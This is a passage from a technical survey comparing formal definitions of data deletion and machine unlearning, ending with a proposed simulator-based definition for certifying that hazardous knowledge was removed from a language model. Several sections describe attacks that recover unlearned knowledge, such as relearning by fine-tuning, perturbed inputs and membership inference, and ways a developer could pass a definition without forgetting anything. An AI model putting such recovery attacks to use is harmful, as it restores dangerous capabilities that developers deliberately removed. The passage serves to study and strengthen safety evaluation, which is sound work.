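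$$(\mathrm{state}^R,\mathrm{view}^R)\approx_{\varepsilon_1}(S(\mathrm{view}^R),\mathrm{view}^R)\approx_{\varepsilon_2}(S(\mathrm{view}^I),\mathrm{view}^I)\approx_{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}(\mathrm{state}^I,\mathrm{view}^I).$$

Weak compliance directly gives the step from the real state to the simulated one. Replacing the real view with the ideal one adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_2$, since otherwise a distinguisher could run the simulator and use the result to tell the views apart. For the last step, Godin and Lamontagne argue that the simulator's output on the ideal view must be close to a genuine state, because otherwise one of the earlier comparisons would have failed. The errors add up to $2\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2$.

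With $\varepsilon_1=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.02$, the bound is 0.06, which looks slightly loose. Weak compliance has to hold for every requester, including a silent one, so the last step should add only $\varepsilon_1$, for a total of 0.04. For the ticket service, $\varepsilon_2$ is 1 because of the leaked bit, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

### Passing without deleting, and deleting without passing

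Both definitions assume that the collector honestly follows its stated procedure. A dishonest collector could always keep a secret copy, and with ordinary computers no user could prove in general that it hadn't. The definitions are meant to help a company that wants to delete data properly but isn't sure whether it does.

A collector could also satisfy weak compliance trivially by sending its entire memory to everyone who contacts it. The simulator would then copy the state from the environment's view, although the collector had deleted nothing. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this but set it aside as something no honest company would do.

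Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, think the problem is more serious. A message board that records who has read each post could meet the weak definition and still keep Alice's posts forever once somebody had read them, because the simulator could recover them from the reader's view. Godin and Lamontagne's own board avoids this only because it doesn't record who reads posts. Cohen, Smith and colleagues conclude that the weak definition requires essentially nothing of a service whose memory need not be secret.

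Some other collectors fail even though they delete faithfully. Suppose a service draws a random string $x$, stores it, and gives the user $y=f(x)$, where $f$ is a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). When the user returns $y$, the service finds $x$ and erases it. This appears to satisfy the strong definition. But the simulator cannot feasibly reproduce the strings that the service still holds for other users, because it would have to recover each $x$ from its $y$.

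Godin and Lamontagne considered giving the simulator the collector's random bits but decided not to because it would weaken the definition further. As a result, their definition rules out some uses of private randomness unrelated to keeping data. They suggest redesigning the service so that the user supplies $x$.

The strong definition also had a flaw in how it treated randomness. Garg and colleagues let the collector reread its random bits at any time and didn't count those bits as part of its state. Cohen, Smith and colleagues noticed that a collector could therefore encrypt its memory with the random bits as the key and avoid deleting anything. They fixed this by letting the collector read each random bit only once, so that it has to store any bits it reuses in its working memory, which the definition covers.

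Some services encrypt every file under its own key and "delete" a file by overwriting the key. This common method fails both definitions because the unreadable file still takes up space, so the size of the memory shows that somebody stored something.

A simulator might also help an independent auditor. Godin and Lamontagne propose that a company publish the code of both its service and the simulator. The auditor could then invent users, run the service with them, feed the other users' messages to the simulator and compare its output with the service's actual memory. They describe this as a heuristic check, which seems right, because it covers only the users and comparisons the auditor thinks of and can't show that the company runs the published code. Still, an auditor can test a published simulator and may find that it fails, which isn't possible when a company only claims that a simulator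 exists.

### Changing what the simulator receives

Cohen, Smith and colleagues propose a definition called *deletion-as-control*. Until a user, Alice, asks for deletion, the service may use her data freely. Afterwards, its state may depend on her data only through the effect the data has already had on other people. If Bob copied her post and published it under his own name, his copy can stay.

The test replays the other users' messages, word for word, to a fresh copy of the service that Alice never contacts. The simulator receives those messages and the original service's random bits and final state. It must produce new random bits that look genuine and that, with the other users' messages alone, lead the fresh copy to exactly the same final state. The original service must therefore end in a state it could plausibly have reached without Alice.

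They illustrate the idea with a service that holds a row of random bits and flips some of them according to each message. Suppose it starts at 0110. Alice sends 1010, which flips the first and third bits and gives 1100. Bob sends 0011, which gives 1111. Alice then asks for deletion, and the service ignores her request. The simulator undoes Bob's message and gives 1100 as the starting state. Bob's message alone would turn 1100 into 1111, and 1100 was as likely a starting state as 0110. The service complies perfectly even though it does nothing, because its state reveals nothing about Alice.

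By similar reasoning, a company that trains a model with differential privacy and then discards the data may ignore later deletion requests. Cohen, Smith and colleagues argue that if one person had almost no influence on the model, there is nothing to remove. They wouldn't accept this argument when a company has collected data without proper consent and a regulator wants it to give up everything it gained, as the US Federal Trade Commission required of the photo app Everalbum in 2021. They also admit that failing their definition doesn't correspond to any particular attack.

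*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that an algorithm can meet the usual standard of machine unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the deleted record, and still reveal that record over a series of releases after the deletion. People may also choose their deletion requests in response to what they have seen, and those choices can carry information. Suppose someone reads Alice's post on a message board and then has Bob's post deleted if Alice mentioned him, or Charlie's if she didn't. After Alice's post is deleted, whether Bob's or Charlie's post is missing still reveals whether she mentioned Bob.

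Under their definition, a simulator given all the data except the deleted record must be able to produce the service's output after the deletion. The simulator may depend on the strategy for choosing requests, but it must work for every dataset and every record. The simulator can't imitate the board in this example, because it can't determine whose post went next without Alice's post.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) survey these definitions in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* and object that such a simulator receives every undeleted record, which is hard to reconcile with protecting the people who remain. Their own simulator receives only the original output and the deleted values, and has to imitate everything an attacker sees during the deletions.

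| Definition | What has to match | What the comparison starts from | Allows a public message board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong deletion-compliance | Collector's state and environment's view | A run with a silent requester | No |
| Weak deletion-compliance | Collector's state, given the environment's view | The environment's view | Yes, though some boards could keep posts that others have read |
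| Deletion-as-control | Collector's state, with believable random bits | The environment's messages and the collector's real state and random bits | Yes |
| Chourasia and Shah | The output after a deletion | All the data except the deleted record | No |

### From a user's records to hazardous knowledge

In a language model, the weights are the state, and the outputs are the view of someone with black-box access. Cohen, Smith and colleagues restrict the state as well as the behaviour because a service that behaves properly now could later publish its memory. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge only from a model's replies faces the same risk, since someone may later steal the weights or the developer may release them.

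Whether a model passes also depends on what the simulator receives. A simulator for an unlearned model would need ordinary scientific knowledge, or no useful model could pass. But if it also received an earlier open release of the same model, it could answer hazardous questions by running that release. The unlearned model could then pass with its hazardous knowledge intact, much like the collector that sends its memory to everyone.

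The idea of a silent requester is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. In Garg and colleagues' definition, each deletion request refers to a particular exchange between a user and the service. Godin and Lamontagne say that formal definitions can cover only data that the requester can show is theirs, which leaves out a defamatory post that somebody else uploaded. Hazardous knowledge has no such owner. Thousands of authors contributed to it and none of them is asking for deletion, so no single party's silence would produce a world without it.

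A developer could treat every relevant document as a separate deletion request, but the errors add up. At an error of 0.011 per request, the bound on the total passes 1 at the 91st document and no longer guarantees anything. Differential privacy is a particularly poor fit, because it limits the influence of any one document while letting the model learn what many documents have in common. Cohen, Smith and colleagues note that if everyone in the training data asked for deletion, a differentially private model could stay unchanged and perform just as well. That may be acceptable for personal data, but a dangerous method described in a thousand papers would remain in the model even after all of them were deleted.

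These definitions also do not make a collector responsible for information that it received from someone else as well. If Alice deletes a recipe that Bob has also posted, the service may keep Bob's copy. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has to deal with both copies.

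## Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data

Most definitions of machine unlearning contain a simulator, although few researchers in the field call it that. The simulator is the program that trains the control model on the retain set, without access to the forget set.

Write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for all the training data, $F$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning method. As a formula, exact unlearning is the requirement

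$$U(A(D),F)\;\equiv\;A(D\setminus F),$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution over weights. This corresponds to the perfect grade of zero-knowledge. The retain set plays the part of the auxiliary input, so nothing that a model could learn from it counts as a trace of $F$.

The definition of zero-knowledge allows any efficient simulator, whereas exact unlearning requires the one that trains only on the retain set. Suppose an unlearning method removes every trace of $F$ but leaves the model slightly worse at everything. Another simulator could train a model on the retain set and then make it worse in the same way, so the unlearned model reveals nothing about $F$. It still fails the definition of exact unlearning because it differs from the control. Meeting that definition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to have lost the influence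 of the forget set.

For some algorithms, exact unlearning is easy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its examples and labels a new one by a vote among the most similar, so deleting an example gives exactly the same result as retraining without it. For neural networks, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) know of no exact method that avoids retraining altogether (*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*). The usual approach is to save copies of the model during training, return to the last copy made before it trained on any of the data to be forgotten (the forget set), and continue from there without that data. This saves little computation when the forget set is scattered through the training data. If one passage in a thousand belongs to the forget set and each training step uses 1,000 random passages, the first step has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

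### What certified removal permits

A looser standard allows the two distributions to differ slightly. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, credit Guo and colleagues with one of the first versions, called certified removal. It borrows its form from differential privacy. For every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in T]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in T]+\delta ,$$

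and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Setting $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0 gives exact unlearning.

A short calculation turns these parameters into an advantage. A distinguisher that examines the weights answers 1 on some set $T$ of models. Let $p$ be the probability that it answers 1 on the unlearned model and $q$ the probability that it does so on the control, so its advantage is $a=p-q$. Applying the first condition to $T$, and the exchanged condition to all the models outside $T$, gives

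$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta,\qquad 1-q\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)+\delta .$$

Adding these gives $1+a\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a)+2\delta$, and therefore

$$a\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

With $\delta=0$, the limits are:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible advantage | Best rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 95% |
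| 5 | 0.99 | 99% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 1 lets a distinguisher be right almost three times in four, and at 5 the certificate rules out almost nothing. But the bound holds for every test anyone could run on the weights, including any number of prompts, because no processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart.

Obtaining the certificate is harder. Guo and colleagues' method works for linear classifiers. It estimates how the best weights would shift if the forgotten record had never been in the training data, moves the weights by that amount, and relies on noise in the original training to hide the remaining error. Later researchers extended the approach to neural networks. But $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are difficult to measure for most approximate methods, as Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.

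### The computational unlearning game

Brimhall and colleagues wanted a standard as strict as the ones cryptographers use for encryption, and they call it computational unlearning. They define it by a game between a challenger, who trains the models, and an attacker:

1. The challenger announces the training algorithm and the unlearning method.
2. The attacker chooses the training data $D$.
3. The challenger trains the original model on $D$ and gives it to the attacker.
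4. The attacker chooses a forget set $F$ from $D$.
5. The challenger makes two models: an unlearned model from the original, and a control from a fresh start on the retain set.
6. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order and presents both models.
7. The attacker guesses which is which.

The method passes if no efficient attacker is right with a probability more than negligibly above one half. In the white-box version, the attacker receives the weights of both models and can do anything with them, including fine-tuning. In the black-box version, it can only send inputs to the two models and read the outputs, though it still has the original model's weights. Retraining would pass automatically, so the definition also needs unlearning to take less computation than retraining. Brimhall and colleagues include this condition, but their printed inequality is reversed.

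This attacker is stronger than most real ones because it knows the method, the data and the original model, and chooses what the model must forget. Brimhall and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a method that withstands such an attacker will also withstand any weaker one.

They used the game to test four unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Bad-teacher unlearning trains the model to respond to the forgotten pictures as an untrained network would. Amnesiac unlearning keeps track of the training batches that included those pictures and tries to reverse their effect. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) finds the weights that matter most to the forgotten pictures and shrinks them. Certified deep unlearning extends certified removal to neural networks.

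The attacker used two scores. The first came from a membership inference attack, in which the attacker uses a model's response to a picture to guess whether that picture was in its training data. For the second, the attacker added a little noise to the forgotten pictures and measured how far each candidate's predictions diverged from the original model's.

All four methods failed. Over 128 trials with random forget sets, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, an advantage of over 0.2, and it did better as the set grew. It was right every time when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 pictures, and also against certified deep unlearning with 1,000 forgotten pictures, at five noise levels from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. The unlearned model's divergence should match the control's at some noise level between 0.001 and 0.01, where Brimhall and colleagues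 expect the second score to work less well.

The two scores exposed different faults. Unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original model than the control did. The heuristic methods, whose designers had judged them by membership scores, often pushed those scores too low, making the unlearned model seem less familiar with the forgotten pictures than a model that had never seen them.

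Hsu and colleagues show how large such errors can be. They used the same network and collection and removed half of one class. Their control got only 9.5% of the forgotten pictures wrong, because it had learned to recognise that class from the other half. After SSD, the model got 66.5% of them wrong. After ordinary further training on the retain set, it got none wrong, like the original model. A noisier version of that training came close to the control, with 10.7% wrong, but a membership attack on it failed only 3.7% of the time, against 22.5% for the control. Matching the control on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will match it on another.

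### Why deterministic methods cannot pass

Brimhall and colleagues also prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass when training is random. The attacker has the original model, so it can run the unlearning method itself and check which of the two candidates matches the result. The control would also match only if a fresh training run happened to end at the same weights, which is extremely unlikely for a neural network.

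If training is deterministic, the attacker, which has the data, can retrain on the retain set to reproduce the control and look for that instead. It can then be fooled only if unlearning produces exactly the same model as retraining. Brimhall and colleagues classify SSD, amnesiac unlearning and the certified methods as deterministic. Of the four methods they tested, only bad-teacher unlearning could pass even in principle.

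These proofs are correct, but they show less about forgetting than they seem to. The attacker recognises the method's output without finding any trace of the forgotten data in it. Shifting every weight by a tiny random amount at the end would defeat the exact comparison of weights without removing any more knowledge. The attacker also already has the original model, which contains everything it learned from $F$. A simulator with the same model could run the unlearning method too, and its output would match exactly. Definitions of zero-knowledge avoid this mismatch by giving the verifier and the simulator the same auxiliary input, but here only the attacker gets the original model.

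Access to the original model is also why certified removal fails this game. The certificate averages over the randomness of training, but anyone with the original model can see how that randomness turned out. Brimhall and colleagues add that certified removal only requires the unlearned model to lie near the control, so it may always lie on the side nearest the original, and an attacker can check for that. They suggest that certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a workable alternative when the original is unavailable.

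For hazardous knowledge, the more relevant case is the one in which the developer has kept the original model secret. Once the original weights are released, an attacker doesn't need to extract anything from the unlearned version. A useful definition would therefore assume that the original is secret and be based on what the unlearned model adds to everything else the attacker has.

### Differential privacy and useless models

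If each training record has almost no influence on a model's answers, the developer might pass the game by doing nothing. Brimhall and colleagues examine a model that makes its answers differentially private by adding fresh noise to each one, paired with an unlearning method that returns the original model unchanged. They prove that this method passes the black-box version of the game only if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both negligible.

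Such a model cannot be useful, because the attacker chooses the forget set and may choose all of the training data. The control is then an untrained network with random weights. The method has left the original model unchanged, so the original must be indistinguishable from the untrained network and can perform no better. For example, suppose that each of 50,000 pictures can affect an answer by an $\varepsilon$ of one billionth. For all the pictures together, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.00005, so no test of a single answer could distinguish the trained model from an untrained one with an advantage above 0.000025.

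The result covers only noise in the answers, and Brimhall and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out useful models whose training is itself private. The result also depends on requiring the advantage to be negligible. They leave a version that allows a small fixed advantage to future work, and a developer would probably need something like it, since an advantage of 0.01 may be acceptable in practice.

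### A game about the data

Tu and colleagues use a different game, in which the attacker sees only the unlearned model. They randomly divide a collection of pictures into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, which is the same size as the forget set and is not used in training. The attacker receives pictures from either the forget set or the test set and must say which set they came from. If the model has truly forgotten the forget set, it does not help the attacker tell the two sets apart. They define unlearning quality as 1 minus the advantage of the best efficient attacker.

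An attacker can do well on a single division by luck. Suppose it answers "forgotten" whenever a picture is easy to recognise, and 70% of the forget set but only 50% of the test set happens to be easy. It would show an advantage of 0.2 even against a control model that had seen neither set. Tu and colleagues repeat the experiment with the two sets exchanged, where the same attacker scores −0.2, so its average is 0. They prove that this swap gives every attacker an average advantage of exactly 0 against retraining, and that averaging over two random divisions usually doesn't.

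They also prove that, under certified removal, the advantage is at most twice the limit derived above. The factor of 2 makes sense because replacing the unlearned model with the control can change the attacker's answers on both forgotten pictures and test pictures.

On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training data to be forgotten, retraining scored 0.993 and SSD scored 0.888. A model with no unlearning scored 0.587, even though it had been trained on the entire forget set. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks, which test one image at a time. So 0.888 is an upper limit on SSD's quality, which a better attack could lower. Models trained with differential privacy, at values of $\varepsilon$ from 50 to 600, scored above 0.93 even without unlearning. The theorem cannot explain those scores, because it allows any advantage at an $\varepsilon$ of 50.

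This game has a serious gap for hazardous knowledge, because a model can pass while retaining that knowledge. Suppose two papers describe the same dangerous method, one in the forget set and the other in the test set. A model that can describe the method perfectly may respond to both papers in the same way, so the attacker cannot tell which was in the forget set and the model passes. The game measures whether a model retains traces of particular documents, but a developer worried about weapons needs to know whether it still has the knowledge they contain.

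### Residual knowledge near forgotten samples

Even when an unlearned model and a control agree on the forgotten pictures, they may disagree on pictures very close to them. Hsu and colleagues change each forgotten picture slightly, many times over, and compare how often the two models still label it correctly:

$$r=\frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model is right on the changed picture}]}{\Pr[\text{control is right on the changed picture}]} .$$

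If the unlearned model classifies 90 of 100 changed copies correctly and the control classifies 75 correctly, then $r=1.2$. Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, they found it in more than 7% of the forgotten pictures with changes of size 0.03, which are hard to see. Two control models trained from different random starts would disagree on some changed pictures, so some of the measured residual knowledge may be due to chance.

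They also present a theorem that such disagreements are inevitable when inputs have many dimensions, but the measurements are better evidence. The theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like real pictures. The probability it guarantees is also at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, or about 0.00003 when $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

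Residual knowledge is compatible with certified removal, because the bound covers any test on the model, including one on a changed picture. However, evaluators who test only the original pictures can miss residual knowledge. The equivalent for a language model might be a reworded question, and some unlearned models answer reworded questions better than the ones used in the unlearning. Hsu and colleagues leave the extension to language models open.

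Their remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to fail on the changed copies as well. With larger changes, it pushes the ratio below 1, which also makes the model different from the control. They consider this more tolerable than residual knowledge, and that seems right for hazardous knowledge, because a model with less knowledge of weapons than the control poses no extra danger, even if the two can be told apart.

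### When retraining exposes other data

Cohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that even perfect retraining, which produces the control model treated so far as the ideal, can harm the people whose data stays in the training set.

Their simplest example is a median. Suppose a service holds 23 numbers: ten 0s, one number $w$ that is either 1/4 or 3/4, and twelve 1s. The median is the twelfth number in order of size, so the service publishes 1. Someone who contributed a 1 then asks the service to delete it. With 22 numbers left, the service takes the eleventh as the median and publishes $w$. The service has done exactly what retraining requires, but it has revealed the number of someone who made no deletion request.

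To address the objection that the fault lies in publishing a median, which always reveals somebody's number, Cohen and colleagues construct a task that an algorithm can do once with differential privacy but that becomes unsafe with retraining. The data includes some blank entries, and their number determines which small batch of questions about the other entries the algorithm must approximately answer. A single batch reveals very little, but an attacker who owns the blank entries can delete a few at a time and get a new batch after each round. Eventually the attacker has answers to every question and can use them to reconstruct almost all the remaining data. The number of blank entries the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the data.

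That task is artificial, but they also attack an ordinary one, in which an algorithm sorts points on a line into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Deleting one point can move another to the other cluster. If the left cluster goes from four points averaging 3 to three points averaging 2, the point that moved was at $4\times3-3\times2=6$. In simulations, an attacker found several other people's points this way by deleting its own.

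Their remedy is the simulator mentioned earlier, which has only the first output and the deleted values to work from. As a formula, the requirement is

$$S\bigl(A(D),\,y_1,\dots,y_k\bigr)\;\approx\;\bigl(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\bigr),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the deleted records and $A(D,y_1)$ is the output after the first deletion. A service that publishes a sum passes, because the simulator can subtract each deleted number from the first total. The median fails. The simulator knows only that the first median was 1 and that somebody deleted a 1, so it cannot tell whether to output 1/4 or 3/4.

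This definition protects only the data that remains. Anyone who sees a sum before and after a deletion can work out the deleted number, and Cohen and colleagues accept that as a risk taken by the person who requested the deletion. A service that ignores every deletion request also meets the definition, because its later outputs are all copies of the first. A developer would need a separate definition to show that a model had forgotten anything.

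### What this means for hazardous knowledge

The attack on retraining requires an attacker who can request deletions and watch the output change, and it harms other people's privacy. A developer who removes virology from a language model chooses the forget set and may release the result only once, and much of the remaining text is public. The attack is a concern if the training data includes private records, such as users' conversations, and the developer releases a new version after each removal. Otherwise, it gives little reason to reject the control model as a standard for hazardous knowledge.

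The median example is still a useful warning that retraining removes the influence of the forgotten records but doesn't limit what can be learned from the remaining ones. If those records still contain or imply the hazardous knowledge, the control may have it too, and an unlearned model that matches that control perfectly is just as dangerous.

The cost of training a control model is a more immediate obstacle. Cryptographers never have to run a simulator, but an evaluator has to train a control to compare with the unlearned model, and unlearning was meant to avoid that training. Hsu and colleagues call retraining impractical at large scale. For a frontier language model, it would mean repeating most of the developer's largest training run for each new forget set.

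One control would not be enough to measure a small advantage either, because the definitions compare distributions. An attacker who guesses at random will rarely be right at least 60% of the time in 128 trials. In ten trials, it has a 38% chance of doing so, and a score of 60% would therefore be almost no evidence of an advantage.

Evaluators could use smaller models. Tu and colleagues found that their ranking of unlearning methods stayed the same when they changed the dataset's size, so they recommend small experiments. But their evidence comes from image classifiers, and a small language model may lack the dangerous ability that the developer wants to remove from a large one.

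Brimhall and colleagues raise another possibility, treating fine-tuning as the training step. The control then starts from the same pretrained model and needs only a second fine-tuning run. This is affordable, but the comparison covers only what the model learned during fine-tuning, because any hazardous knowledge in the pretrained model would also be in the control. A developer's training records cannot replace a control, since researchers have shown how to forge them. The most direct substitute is a large model trained from the start on filtered data.

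## A simulator definition for removed hazardous knowledge

Most definitions that compare an unlearned model with a control model concern whether particular records left traces. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge wants to claim instead that nobody can use the model to get dangerous answers they couldn't have got without it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists, among the field's remaining needs, formal frameworks that can certify the absence of knowledge.

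The definition below combines published ideas, but the researchers who published them did not propose it. The simulator and the auxiliary input come from zero-knowledge proofs, the control model from machine unlearning, and the held-out questions from experiments on relearning.

### Five choices

To make "the knowledge" measurable, the definition uses a distribution of questions with known answers, such as a large bank from which an evaluator draws at random. The questions are held out, meaning that the attacker sees neither them nor their answers before the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) follows a design of this kind by Deeb and Roger. It divides the facts to be forgotten into two parts that share as little information as possible, and applies the unlearning method to both. The attack then fine-tunes the model on one part, which has 80% of the facts, and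 the test covers the other 20%.

The simulator receives a control model, so the definition's strictness depends on which data was left out of that model's training. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two aims that are usually both called unlearning. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent, and compare the result with a model trained without any example of that concept.

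Suppose the training data contains 5,000 papers on a dangerous technique, and the developer can identify only 1,000 of them. A control for unlearning is trained on none of the 5,000, but a control for untraining is still trained on the other 4,000 and may explain the technique well. If no single paper mattered much, leaving the model unchanged might be the best way to untrain it.

Hazardous knowledge calls for the stricter control, although Triantafillou and colleagues admit that developers usually can't list every relevant example. They also exclude abilities as general as edge detection, which may not come from any natural set of examples. Hazardous knowledge probably includes some abilities with identifiable sources and some without. Reciting a published protocol has fairly clear sources, but working out why an experiment failed may draw on the whole of science. Even with the definition,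 nobody knows how to specify the control for the second ability.

If an adversary sees only the model's outputs, the definition must limit the number of queries, because small leaks can add up. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, describe an exchange in which Alice answers Bob's questions about a number too large for him to factor. Each one-bit answer gives him little, but once he has as many answers as the number has binary digits, he can factor it. An adversary with the weights can query the model as many times as its computing time allows, and can also fine-tune it.

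The adversary has auxiliary input, which includes any papers, notes or output from other models it already holds. In experiments this is usually a set of texts or solved questions for fine-tuning, so we call it the relearning set, $R$. The adversary can inspect the model before deciding which parts of $R$ to use. $R$ doesn't include the original model's weights, which the definition assumes are secret.

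Both the adversary and the simulator need a limit on computing time. Cryptographers usually require running time to grow no faster than some power of the problem's size, but that sets no limit for a single model of fixed size, so an evaluator would have to choose a specific one, such as 1,000 hours on one graphics processor. The simulator's limit matters as much as the adversary's because, with unlimited time, a simulator might rediscover a dangerous technique from basic chemistry, and a model that describes the technique in full would then pass the test.

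### Two versions of the definition

Write $M$ for the unlearned model, $C$ for the control and $S$ for the simulator. The strong version requires a simulator that turns the control into weights that look like the unlearned model's:

$$(M,R)\;\approx_{\eta}\;(S(C,R),R).$$

The symbol $\approx_\eta$ means that no distinguisher within the budget has an advantage above a stated tolerance $\eta$. As in earlier definitions, we compare distributions. The simulator may return the control unchanged or alter it first, for example by making it slightly worse at everything. The distinguisher represents an evaluator, so it may use the held-out questions and their answers.

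The task-based version counts only the dangerous answers. Let $q$ be a random held-out question and $a$ its answer. For every adversary $B$ within its budget, there must be a simulator with a similar budget that does nearly as well:

$$\forall B\;\exists S:\quad \Pr[B(M,R,q)=a]\;\le\;\Pr[S(C,R,q)=a]+\eta .$$

This simulator produces answers instead of weights, and neither it nor the adversary sees $a$. The task-based version is close to capability control, which *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes as setting hard limits on a model's behaviour that should hold even when someone tries to get around them.

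The inequality is one-sided, so a model with less hazardous knowledge than the control passes. A developer could therefore also pass by releasing random weights. Brimhall and colleagues worry about the same trick in their game and require the models to be useful. That condition hardly matters in their game, because anyone could tell random weights from a trained control, but the task-based version needs it. A developer could promise, for example, that the unlearned model scores within two points of the control on ordinary exams.

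### A relearning gap is a distinguishing advantage

Any model that meets the strong version also meets the task-based one. To prove this, take any adversary $B$ and use it to build a distinguisher. The distinguisher receives a set of weights, either the unlearned model's or the simulator's, and does the following:

1. It runs $B$'s attack on the weights, for example by fine-tuning them on $R$.
2. It draws one held-out question at random and puts it to the resulting model.
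3. It outputs 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The distinguisher outputs 1 exactly as often as the attack $B$ answers correctly, both on the unlearned model and on the simulator's weights. Its advantage is therefore the difference between $B$'s two accuracies. The strong version limits every advantage to $\eta$, so $B$'s accuracy is at most $\eta$ higher on the unlearned model than on the simulator's weights.

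This gives us the simulator for the task-based version, which makes the imitation from the control, runs $B$'s attack on it and answers the question. It needs the same resources as $B$, plus those for making the imitation, which are zero if the control can serve as the imitation unchanged. The proof also requires the distinguisher to have enough resources for the attack and one question.

Suppose that fine-tuning on $R$ brings the unlearned model to 60% on the held-out questions and the control to 30%. With one question, the distinguisher has an advantage of $0.60-0.30=0.30$. Now suppose it asks 20 questions and answers 1 when at least nine answers are right. If each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the distinguisher answers 1 about 94% of the time for the unlearned model and 11% for the control, an advantage of 0.83. The strong version with a tolerance of 0.30 would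 therefore rule out this model, even though its gap on a single question only equals that tolerance.

Under certified removal with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, the probability of any outcome can shrink by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.72. If the control answers wrongly 70% of the time after relearning, the unlearned model must still answer wrongly at least $0.70/2.72$, or 26%, of the time, so its accuracy could be as high as 74%, compared with the control's 30%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its accuracy could be at most 33%, a much more useful guarantee.

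If the unlearned model reaches 60% and the control reaches 30% under the same attack, the two models are distinguishable. But this gap does not necessarily refute the unlearning claim under the task-based version, which lets the simulator choose its own attack. The control might also have reached 60% with a higher learning rate. An evaluator should therefore tune the attack on the control as carefully as on the unlearned model, because otherwise the gap may only reflect better tuning on the unlearned model.

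### Teaching and recovering

If a model passes a test after an attacker fine-tunes it on the answers, the attacker has taught it the answers. If it passes after being fine-tuned on unrelated facts from the same field, the answers were probably in the weights already. Many real cases fall between these two. The definition separates what the attacker taught from what was already in the weights by giving $R$ to both sides, as zero-knowledge does with auxiliary input, so anything $R$ can teach a model without the hazardous knowledge counts equally for both.

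*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measures something else, the accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack minus its accuracy before. Three illustrative cases show how this can differ from a comparison with the control:

| What happened | Unlearned model, before → after (%) | Control, after (%) | Gain on the same model | Gap to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ taught most of the answers | 30 → 60 | 57 | 30 | 3 |
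| The model recovered the answers | 30 → 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unlearning did nothing | 60 → 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The gain on one model can't separate the first two cases, and it makes complete failure look like perfect success. To guard against both mistakes, the experimenters choose facts with little in common, so that the attack should teach very little about the test, and they report accuracy before and after the attack as well as the difference. If the facts really are independent, a control should gain almost nothing, and the accuracy after the attack is mostly enough to judge whether the knowledge was removed. The control still checks that assumption, since fine-tuning might, for instance, teach any model how to handle the question format.

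A model can fail an absolute standard by repeating what an attacker has just taught it. *RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025), a benchmark for image models, calls unlearning robust if the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one and also resists attempts to recover what it forgot. For models that generate images, the formal condition requires that no input produce something close to the original model's output on the forgotten data. A model that can copy its input would fail, even if it were a retrained control, because an attacker could put in the forgotten picture and get it back. The equivalent attack on a language model is to type in a dangerous recipe and ask the model to repeat it.

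Their experiments include a control, a network retrained without the forgotten data. In one experiment, they removed a whole class from networks trained on CIFAR-10, then made very small changes to pictures from that class to bring the old answers back. After ordinary further training on the retain set, a network could still recognise 21% of the pictures, and the attack raised this to nearly 100%. With SalUn, which changes mainly the weights most relevant to the forgotten data, the figure rose from 0% to 27%. The retrained network stayed at 0%. The attacker had full access to the original model, so the changes to the pictures might have supplied the answers, but the control's score is good evidence that they didn't.

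### How much should the definition ask?

A model can fail the strong version because of harmless traces of the removed data. Suppose an unlearned model can no longer describe any method from the removed virology papers but still remembers who wrote them. A distinguisher that prompts for the authors' names could have an advantage close to 1, since the control never saw the papers. The model would then fail the strong version, even though the names wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. It could still pass the task-based version.

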